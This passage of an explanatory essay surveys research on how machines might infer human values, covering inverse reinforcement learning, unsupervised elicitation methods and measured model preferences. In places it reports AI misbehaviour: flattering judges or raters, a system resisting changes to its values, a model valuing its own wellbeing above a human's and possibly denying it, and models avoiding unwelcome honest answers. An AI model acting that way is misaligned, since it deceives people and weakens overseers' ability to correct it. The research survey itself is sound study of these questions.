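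A machine could gain some of this understanding by copying how people reason about each other. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recounts a proposal from 2009 that people do something close to inverse reinforcement learning. They imagine how a rational person would act under different goals, then infer someone's goals from the behaviour they see. If this is right, a machine that assumes people are roughly rational is making the same assumption people make about each other.

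Other assumptions concern preferences about one's own preferences. Gorman and Armstrong's examples include a rule that moral values matter more than tastes, and a wish to be rid of one's unconscious prejudices and fears. A rule of this kind could settle whether the system should buy Ana's biscuits. If she wishes she didn't want them, the system should stop buying them if it ranks such wishes above cravings, and keep buying them if it ranks cravings higher. Ana may have her own view of the ranking, but the system would then need a rule for how much weight to give that view.

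A third approach is to watch people do tasks whose reward is already known. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses a calibration phase in which a person receives a reward function and gives feedback as if it were their own, such as by demonstrating the task or comparing two attempts. The system then picks the β that makes this feedback most likely. This simple method works for later tasks only if people pursue their own goals about as carefully as goals a researcher gives them.

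Nearly all these methods also assume that a stable reward function exists. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) disputes this. It describes people as completing patterns learned from their society, and constructing "preferences" on the spot from their memories, the company they are in and their sense of identity. The paper argues that Occam's razor favours this account, which needs one mechanism, over rational-choice theories, which need a maximiser and a separate utility function for every context. This argument is weak, because a network trained by a lifetime of social experience would also take an enormous amount of information to describe. The doubt about stability is harder to dismiss. If Ana eats differently with friends than she does alone, a reward function inferred from her meals alone may describe only those meals.

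### Learning the mistakes

If nobody knows exactly how people go wrong, a system could perhaps learn that from data as well. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A system that instead attributed her behaviour to a taste for immediate pleasure might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

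Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner and assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. With this assumption alone, the network could still learn the reversed pair, so they tried two further assumptions. One version of the system learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others. The second version had no known rewards. It started from a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

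The demonstrators were simulated agents in small mazes. Six made no random errors. Of these, one was optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. The other two overvalued immediate rewards, and only one of them could foresee its own temptations. The remaining six were the same agents with random errors added. The researchers then computed the optimal plans for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the possible true reward these plans earned.

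| What the system assumed about the demonstrator | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| optimal | 67.0% |
| noisily rational | 79.7% |
| planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| planner learned with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating the impossibility theorem experimentally. When the demonstrator was optimal, the version without the near-optimal start predicted 72.4% of the demonstrator's moves in mazes with new walls but recovered only 2.6% of the reward. The version with that start predicted only 63.6% of the moves but recovered 88.5% of the reward. A developer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the version that was much worse at recovering the reward.

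Learning the planner introduced error, because a neural network only approximates planning. With optimal demonstrators, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, against 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, but their full results are more mixed. The exact planner did better with all six demonstrators that had no random noise, but its score fell to 8.7% with the noisy version of the optimal agent, and its average over all twelve was 71.9%. The approximate planner was therefore the better choice when the exact one made a bad enough assumption about noise. All the experiments were simulated, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people may have different biases in different tasks.

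### When an assumption is nearly right

No model of human error will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate found that a model that assumes perfect rationality is reliable only if the person is perfectly rational. With a model of noisy rationality, the person's errors don't have to follow the model's formula. The inferred reward still gives the correct optimal policy as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. To rank all policies correctly, however, the learner's model can be wrong only about β.

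They also found that the learner must know exactly how much the person discounts later rewards. They expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward function, but left this for later work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that it might not. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies identically) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor, or about how the world responds to actions, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

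The reason is a kind of reward that cancels itself out. Give every square s on the board a number Φ(s), and add

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. The agent repays on leaving a square what it gained on entering, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and nobody's behaviour changes. The learner therefore can't tell from behaviour which Φ is right. Suppose it assumes that γ is 0.91 when the person's γ is really 0.90. Rewards that cancel at 0.91 leave a remainder of 0.01 · Φ(s′) at 0.90. If Φ is 10,000 for one square, the remainder is a reward of 100 for each visit to that square, on a board where the good exit pays 1.

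A sensible learner might never consider such a large Φ. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the learner to certain reward functions could avoid the problem, but someone would then have to make sure they included the true one.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can change the inferred reward even more by their measure. If Joe picked tea on 50.1% of mornings, a system that assumes noisy rationality would infer a slight preference for tea, and at 49.9% it would infer an equally slight preference for coffee. The measure ignores the size of rewards, so it counts this as a complete reversal. Joe might not mind, since he hardly cares which drink he gets, so a large distance on this measure doesn't always mean a large loss to the person.

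Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too proved that a tiny bias can cause a huge error, but their proof needs someone whose bias affects exactly the actions that the system happened to record. They consider this unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they showed that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average error in the model of the person

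so halving the error in the model halves the bound. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition says that making chocolate more rewarding never causes someone who prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks it. But small modelling errors did little harm in their tests, which used simulated biases in grid mazes and a moon-landing game, as well as a bias derived from real people's play.

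Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems don't have. They also object to using squared error, because two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs are very close by that measure but rank all policies in opposite orders. The two groups are partly answering different questions, since Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can guarantee in the worst case, and Hong and colleagues ask what usually happens with ordinary errors.

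More recent work takes the second approach. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the expert behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward close to the true one. This covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal, which is the kind of error that Skalse and Abate's theorems permit. Under this assumption, the learned reward does about as well in new environments as the expert would. Applying this result to a real person requires the further assumption that their errors are of this kind.

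### Values nobody has shown

Even with a perfect model of Ana's mistakes, the robot could infer her values only in situations where she makes a choice. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls the problem of inferring values in other situations the value generalisation problem. De Font-Reaulx gives the example that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. More capable systems will meet more such cases, including new technologies and disasters that nobody has yet lived through.

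He argues that the problem is easier than it looks because people value many things as means to others. A system that knows this structure can infer one value from another. In his account, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself, and each impact is the difference that o makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of some other outcome x. Suppose Miriam would count flu as a loss of 100 and believes that a vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 2%. Then being vaccinated is worth 0.08 × 100 = 8 to her, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself. A standard learner that saw her get the injection might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated, and miss that she wants to avoid flu.

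This could greatly reduce the number of values a system has to learn one by one. The system still has to know what Miriam believes and assume that she reasons sensibly from those beliefs, and the chain has to end in things she values for themselves. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what to do when a value depends on a false belief. If someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless, a system could serve their current wish or the one they would have if they knew smoking was harmful.

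A system may also have to decide which feature of a choice mattered. Suppose a person always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could learn to look for good explanations or for family doctors, and both rules fit every past choice. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of which rule language models follow.

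They combined eleven values, such as justice, loyalty to promises and tradition, with twenty surface preferences, such as formal or informal language. Each model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which the preferred value and the preferred surface feature always went together. For instance, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoided harm and wrote formally to one that was fair and wrote informally. The model then had to predict which assistant the user would choose if the styles were swapped, so that the harm-avoiding assistant wrote informally and the fair one wrote formally.

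Across nine models and 104,725 usable answers, the models followed the value only 30% of the time and usually followed the style instead. Guessing would have given 50%, so it doesn't explain the result. The number of examples made almost no difference, as expected when every example supports both rules equally. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The rate varied by value, from well below average for keeping promises to 51% for tradition.

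Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which values the options expressed, the models could match options to values accurately. Their difficulty seems to have been inferring the value behind a list of choices.

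The benchmark doesn't show that people would do much better. In one check, participants predicted the user's choice correctly in 91% of cases, but they already knew which value the user preferred. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may score differently. Ashkinaze and colleagues also accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable, since some people care more about how an assistant writes than about its ethics. When the examples fit both rules perfectly, a preference for the deeper rule has to come from outside the examples, and in this test it came from the people who designed the scoring.

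### When a concept comes apart

Armstrong's approach to this problem is *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a system trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The system then learns to change the writing, so it can put "happy" on an unsmiling face, and its training doesn't determine whether this earns the reward.

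Armstrong wants the system to notice the split and produce several possible meanings of its reward. Here, one rewards the smile and the other rewards the word. A person can then choose between them, which takes far less work than defining happiness.

Even the number of candidates depends on a judgement. Armstrong gives the example of images showing one digit above another, where the two digits always match in training. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could use hundreds, because every curve of each digit also predicts the label. Armstrong's group found that new unlabelled images can help narrow these down. A system given many images with a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, can detect that the top and bottom digits vary separately, but the images don't show which digit should determine the label.

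Moral concepts have changed in a similar way. Armstrong's example is the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he considers a successful extrapolation even though it went beyond what its writers intended. He knows of no theory that implies such extrapolations must succeed or must fail, and thinks the question needs experiments.

### How much has to be added

Armstrong has guessed that a few assumptions will probably be enough for a system to infer values, though perhaps more than some optimists believe. People already produce huge amounts of data about what they care about, and a system with the right basic assumptions could learn from it. He worries that people produce this data for other people, who fill in what the data leaves out. For example, few records of an angry person are labelled to show that the person is unhappy.

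Gorman and Armstrong make a seemingly opposite claim, that writing out a full list of assumptions by hand would be "prohibitively complex". The two claims are compatible, because a few assumptions might allow a system to learn the rest. The two sides still disagree about how much information people have to supply beyond the behaviour itself, and how much of it other data could provide, but neither offers an estimate.

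The experiments support both views to some extent. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, the single assumption that demonstrators were close to optimal raised the recovered reward from 2.6% to 86.4%, but those agents wanted only to reach certain squares. In the Deep Value Benchmark, where the choices involved moral values, an explicit instruction to follow those values gained only three percentage points. The number of assumptions can also be a poor guide, because the misspecification results show that a single slightly wrong discount factor can undo the guarantees that the other assumptions provide.

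Gorman and Armstrong expect developers to proceed by trial and error, adding assumptions, watching what the system does, and refining the assumptions in response. They warn that a powerful system might resist changes while its values were still unfinished. They add that programmers may introduce assumptions without realising it when they correct "obvious" errors or give data "obvious" labels. For example, if Ana's robot stops buying biscuits and a programmer reports this as a bug, the programmer has assumed that Ana still wants biscuits.

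## What machine searches find when nobody labels the answers

Letting a machine search for values by itself might avoid the need for assumptions about people's mistakes. Researchers have proposed selecting agents over many generations, looking for a concept of value inside a trained network, and having a model label moral claims in whatever way fits together best. Some of these searches reach similar answers from different starting points. However, the models have usually learned from human writing, often much of the same writing, so their agreement is weak evidence that they discovered any values independently.

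### Selecting agents by their results

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book on the risks of advanced AI, considers evolution as a way of giving an AI values. An evolutionary search repeatedly produces new candidates, for instance by combining old ones, and removes those that do badly on a test. According to *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to the book, the hope is that it may not be too hard to select digital agents with desirable values, since humans evolved to have values that humans find desirable.

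The human example is weaker evidence than it looks. Evolution produced both human values and the people who judge them, so people might have approved of their values whatever those values were. Human goals also differ from what evolution selected for, so a programmer who had used evolution to make creatures that wanted descendants above all else would have failed.

Bostrom worries that a search can produce something that passes its formal test but isn't what the designer wanted. Suppose a team wants helpful agents and keeps the ones that human judges score highest. An honest agent with a helpfulness of 8 scores 8, but an agent with a helpfulness of 6 scores 9 because flattering the judges adds 3 points. The team therefore keeps the flatterer over the honest agent. The team could replace the judges with an automatic test that flattery doesn't affect, but the search would then favour whatever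 that test happened to measure.

*The Selfish Machine* argues that selection by people is more like domestication than natural selection, because people can plan ahead and choose traits they like, such as docility and obedience. This may make AI evolution less dangerous than a struggle for survival. It also means that a docile AI would reflect the preferences of the people who selected it.

### A concept of values inside the network

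*Alignment By Default* (2020), by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, explores the idea that a machine might form a concept of human values while learning to predict the world. Wentworth begins by imagining a simulation of some people, molecule by molecule. It would contain all the information about their values, since it could predict anything they did. But an engineer who wanted a machine to serve those values would still have to find them among the molecules. Wentworth calls this "pointing" to the values and thinks it is harder than learning them. Ana's robot had the same problem, because it could predict every supper but its predictions didn't determine whether it should buy biscuits.

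Wentworth takes some hope from neural networks. A molecular simulation of a forest wouldn't mark out the trees either, but networks trained only to make predictions often develop a neuron, or a simple pattern across a few neurons, that responds to trees. He thinks this happens because a tree is a *natural abstraction*, a concept that summarises what matters about a thing from far away. For someone across a field, a tree's height might matter, but the position of each molecule doesn't. A network with limited capacity predicts better if it stores the summary instead of the molecular detail. Wentworth expects "human" to be a natural abstraction too, and expects humans to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values.

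Developers would then have to get an AI to act on this representation. They could look for it directly, but Wentworth warns that nobody knows what kind of thing to look for, so they might not recognise it. They could also train the AI on rough human feedback and hope it uses its existing concept of human values to predict the feedback. The feedback would have to be good enough to suggest human values, but too noisy for the AI to work out how people produce it. If raters consistently rewarded flattery, for example, the AI would predict their feedback better by learning about the raters than by using its concept of human values. Wentworth says there may be no amount of noise that meets both conditions.

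He gives this last step a 10–20% chance of working if the simple representation exists. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, which fits his overall short-term estimate of about 10%. He halves that estimate for the long term. He presents all these figures as personal guesses.

The usual reply is that a system can have a concept of human values without pursuing them. Bostrom expects a superintelligent AI to understand what its programmers intended, and thinks the hard part is making it care. Ernest Davis disagrees in a review of Bostrom's book, which the reading-group guide quotes. He argues that an AI good at manipulating people would have to understand their morality, and he doesn't see why it would then be hard to get it to follow that morality. But his example seems to support Bostrom, since a con artist also has to know what people consider honest and uses this knowledge to cheat them.

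Davis suggests choosing a group of admirable people who have died and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He offers this only as a minimum standard, and it could be a reasonable one. But somebody would have to choose the people, as with Gabriel's moral expert.

### Looking for truth without labels

It has proved difficult to find a concept inside a network without labels even when the concept is less disputed than human values. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS, to find out which statements a language model represents as true. CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". A small formula called a probe reads the network's internal activity for each text and gives a number p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to make the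 following as small as possible, added up over all the questions:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first part is 0 when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of opposite answers should. The second part discourages the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. The hope was that few features of a network other than its knowledge would behave like this.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can pass this test perfectly. For instance, h could be 1 if the question contains the word "cat" and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes the first part (h − h)², which is 0. The second part is also 0, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the test of fit can't rule out any of these features. The proof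 shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see which ones training would find.

Researchers tested CCS and two other unsupervised methods on film reviews, which a probe should sort into positive and negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, all three methods sorted the reviews no better than chance. The other two methods sorted the texts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting values. In a more realistic version, each text said that an expert called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review.

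Even a successful CCS probe only divides statements into two groups, without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues needed labels to decide, and chose the assignment that matched the known answers more than half the time. The minus sign that reversed Ana's likes and dislikes created the same ambiguity.

### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried a search with a stronger test. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization or ICM, starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. It gives the model a set of claims and searches for the true-or-false labels that score highest on

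U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions)

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and α is the weight on the first part. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is the claim that honesty is more harmless than lying, and its reverse. The second is the claim that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and its reverse. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible labellings. Two are inconsistent because they favour honesty in one pair and dishonesty in the other. The other two are consistent but exact opposites, since one favours honesty and correct code and the other favours lying and cheating. The labelling that favours honesty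 scores higher only because the model learned from human writing to associate the word "harmless" with honesty.

ICM begins with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or changes one label at a time. It repairs contradictions, keeps changes that raise the score, and sometimes accepts a change that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues trained models on the finished labels and compared them with models they trained on labels from people or from the benchmark.

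| Task | Accuracy with supplied labels | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy of CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

In the last row, the supplied labels came from one person per example, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four people. ICM therefore predicted the majority's opinion slightly better than training on individual opinions did. This is impressive, but the test measures agreement with people. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. One of Anthropic's own reward models scored it as highly, on average, as a version that used human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and code.

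The search also seems to reach roughly the same labels from different starting points. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately, because later steps corrected most of the errors. This is some evidence of convergence, but every run used the same pretrained model and so could draw on the same concept of truth.

They also designed a task to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. A private taste can be perfectly consistent, but ICM finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

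### Moral judgements from the same search

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On a sample of 2,024 judgements from a large collection of crowdsourced opinions, ICM's labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time for all four models. On ETHICS, a benchmark that separates several kinds of moral question, one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 65% to 86% on everyday morality, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two experiences was more pleasant.

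They conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning abilities that can be brought out without human supervision. The results suggest that the models contain a good deal of information about morality, but don't show that the models worked it out for themselves. English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the short ETHICS scenarios, and the benchmark's creators discarded cases on which people disagreed too much. Many of the longer cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and models trained on much of the internet may have learned from many similar discussions. A high score therefore means the model can reproduce judgements most of these people shared. It couldn't show that the model had found a moral truth they had missed, because the benchmark would mark that answer wrong.

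### How much guidance was left

The search needs less human labelling than ordinary training, but it still depends on people. People wrote the phrase "more helpful, harmless, and honest" that defined what the model judged, and they chose the claims and the consistency rules. In a forum post also called *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues accept that the method needs human input, such as a task description or a written set of principles. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as the search's prior and describes the whole process as semi-supervised, even though the search itself uses no labels.

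In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found a more direct leak in the misconceptions task. One of them, Fabien Roger, had also worked on the original ICM paper. They report that the consistency rule came from the correct answers, because it required claims with the same true label to get the same predicted label. For example, four claims name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. All four count as false, so the rule requires the model to give them the same label. If the model can tell that one is wrong, it can infer that the other three are wrong too.

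They also found that much simpler methods work nearly as well. Showing a model a few examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the improvement that came from showing it many correct ones, presumably because even badly labelled examples make the task clearer. Feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples, and removing contradictions, recovered 83–100%. But when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, while labels from the simple methods mostly didn't help further.

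Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on two datasets, although they confirmed their settings with the original researchers. On the task of picking the more helpful answer, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Stopping at the peak would have required checking the labels against the correct answers, which an unguided search does not have.

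A second follow-up, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), used harder data. It replaced ICM with feeding predictions back, which takes less compute, and tested this method alongside CCS and several others. One dataset contained politicians' claims, labelled both for accuracy and for political leaning. When the prompt asked which claims were accurate, nearly every method still sorted them mostly by political leaning.

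Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to maths problems with contested political opinions. They wanted the methods to give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics, but the scores were about as confident on both. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to read values off such a search, because a confident answer might reflect only a familiar slogan. The decision that political opinions should get middling scores was itself a value judgement, and someone who thinks some of these opinions are plainly true would have judged the methods differently.

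### Do larger models come to share preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the preferences that models already have instead of searching for correct labels. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. From the choices, they estimated an average value μ and a spread σ for each outcome, using the formula

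P(model picks x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ turns the gap into a probability. If x is worth 1 more than y and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should pick x about 92% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more the model behaves as if it had a single, consistent ranking.

The formula fitted larger models better. Among the largest, preferences formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. Larger models' rankings were also more similar to each other, including across model families, which Mazeika and colleagues call *utility convergence*.

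Few people would defend some of these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They got the first figure by fitting a curve of the form a · ln(N) + b to the value the model placed on saving N lives in each country, then comparing the curves. They didn't ask the model directly, and they note that it may deny such preferences if asked. On such a curve, going from one life to ten adds as much value as going from ten to a hundred. A modest difference between two countries can therefore become a tenfold difference in lives, but the results still show that a consistent ranking can be a bad one.

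Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models become more alike because they trained on overlapping data, which seems the most natural explanation. Developers also train most assistants to be helpful and inoffensive, which could make their answers more similar without the models having learned anything about what is good.

Measurement noise could also explain part of the trend. Smaller models choose less consistently, which makes their scores noisier, and noise makes any two sets of scores look less alike. Suppose that the true preferences of any two models have a correlation of 0.8, whatever their size. If half the variation in the small models' scores is noise, their measured correlation will be only 0.4. If 5% of the variation in the large models' scores is noise, theirs will be 0.76. The larger models would then seem to have converged even though their true preferences were no more alike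 than the small models'. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole result, but a study of convergence would need to rule it out.

Critics have mostly questioned whether the measured preferences are stable and whether they affect behaviour. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models showed in short answers and in long ones. A model's choice between "A" and "B" may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it would give in an essay. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that stated preferences, on which Mazeika and colleagues mainly relied, often differ from what people and models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) makes a similar point. It describes earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

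In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) answer part of this criticism. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, even if helpful. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models, as in Mazeika and colleagues' study. So some preferences do seem to affect what models do. Wang and colleagues add that training objectives don't explain many of these preferences, but they could still come from human text, since people also complain about tedious work, avoid giving bad news, and write about both.

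### Two copies of one model in conversation

Letting models talk freely, with no task and almost no instructions, might seem the closest thing to an unguided search. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model, describes such conversations between two copies of the model. Almost all of them turned to consciousness and the nature of the models' own existence, and many then moved on to gratitude and spiritual themes. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to produce it.

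This was striking because it happened so reliably, but the conversations were not independent searches. Both speakers were the same network, so each was likely to go along with whatever the other tended to say. A small tendency can then grow quickly. If each reply were 10% warmer than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as warm as the opening message. The result might therefore show only that the model leans slightly towards warm, philosophical conversation and that nobody was there to change the subject. The two copies might also keep returning to a topic without valuing it. To test that, researchers would have to see whether the model gave up anything else to pursue the topic.

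### What a cleaner experiment would withhold

To test whether machines discover values independently, researchers would have to remove the most likely source of agreement, which is human writing about values. They could train several models on collections of text that share no documents, and leave out moral advice, religious teaching, law and online arguments about who behaved badly. They would also have to skip the later training that turns a model into a polite assistant. None of the studies above runs this test.

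Filtering moral text out of the training data would be difficult because values appear almost everywhere in language. A model could learn a lot about what people dislike from the word "murder", from insurance prices, or from which characters in a novel come to a bad end. Researchers could remove the text in stages and measure how much the models still agree after each one. Falling agreement would support the shared-data explanation. If the models continued to agree, the cause might be something deeper than shared data, or moral text that the filter had missed.

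Asking models about trivial tastes would help to show whether they agree about values because they have discovered correct answers or because of their training. Suppose models that agree about honesty also agree about the best colour and the nicest number between 1 and 100. Most people would suspect that something in the training produced both kinds of agreement, not that the models had discovered the correct number.

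The researchers would also have to keep their own answers out of the search. Before looking at any results, they would need to set rules for choosing a run, stopping the search and deciding between two opposite labellings, although these rules would still be their own choices.

The strictest version of such a search would use no human text and would let artificial agents learn from scratch in a simulated world, so any values they shared could not have come from the same books. But somebody would have to design that world, and the design could produce the agreement. For example, cooperation may appear in every run if food is scarce and agents can get it only by working together, while theft may appear instead if one agent can easily take everything.

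## Whether people's values converge when they reflect

People search for values too, by learning new facts, hearing arguments and noticing that two of their principles conflict. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether everyone who did this well enough would end up with the same values. If so, designers could leave the choice of values to human reflection, and it would matter much less whose reflection they started from.

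### What a wiser version of you would want

According to one simple theory, it is good for people to get what they want. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), the philosopher David Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart. She doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail, so getting what she wants would not be good for her.

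Philosophers who base value on desire usually say that the desires that count are the ones a person would have if she knew more. They therefore need an *idealisation procedure*, a specified way of improving a person's values, such as giving her more information or time to reflect, or making her values more consistent. In Peter Railton's version, what is good for you is what a fully informed you, free of errors in reasoning, would want your actual self to want. Railton distinguishes the two selves because they may need different things. A version of you that knew every street would not need a map, but would want you to carry one. Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, and finds them in the work of Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Richard Brandt as well as Railton.

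*Against utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's work, explains that philosophers who idealise usually think the advisor's response makes something valuable, rather than detecting a value that was already there. Someone with a good watch is a better judge of the time because there is a correct time for the watch to match, but on this view the advisor has no correct answer to match. Nobody can therefore test an idealisation procedure by counting how often it gets the right answer.

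Sobel doubts that a fully informed advisor would be a good guide, and argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the whole approach is unworkable. One of his reasons, which Murphy (1999) quotes, is that people value things as they do partly because of limits the advisor no longer has. For example, someone who knew how every story ended might no longer see the point of suspense. The objection has less force against modest improvements, as with the woman in Sobel's example, who needed to learn only one thing about her sweetheart.

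### Michael Smith's case for convergence

Even if everyone had a reliable advisor, the advisors might disagree. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that they probably wouldn't. *Converging on values* (Hubin, 1999) explains that Smith wanted to reconcile three beliefs that seem to conflict: that moral claims are objective, that they motivate people, and that motivation depends on each person's own desires. If all fully rational people would desire the same things, a moral claim could be objective and still be connected to what people want.

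In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) sets out what Smith means by "fully rational". A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she deliberates correctly, which includes imagining the options properly and choosing means that work. She is not depressed or apathetic, and she tries to make her desires coherent. None of these conditions specifies what she must desire. If caring about other people were one of them, rational people would agree about that by definition, and their agreement would be much less interesting.

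Smith accepts that tastes differ, as when he prefers beer and someone else prefers wine. But both can agree that a person who prefers wine has a reason to go to a good wine bar, so Smith counts the preference as part of that person's circumstances. Sobel thinks this is a clever way to deal with tastes, but points out that people also have ideals. He borrows the distinction between tastes and ideals from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, and he wants to avoid it even if he comes to desire it.

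Full convergence would therefore require rational people to agree about which of their preferences are ideals, and to share those ideals. Some ideals have little to do with morality. Sobel mentions people who want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about looking fashionable, while others treat clothes as a matter of taste. It is hard to see what fact or argument would lead these two groups to agree.

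Smith's main evidence is that moral arguments tend to produce agreement. He thinks the best explanation is that people are converging on moral truths they can discover by reasoning alone. He adds that people already share much moral language, that arguments helped end past disputes that seemed as stuck as today's, and that some present disagreements clearly come from bad reasoning.

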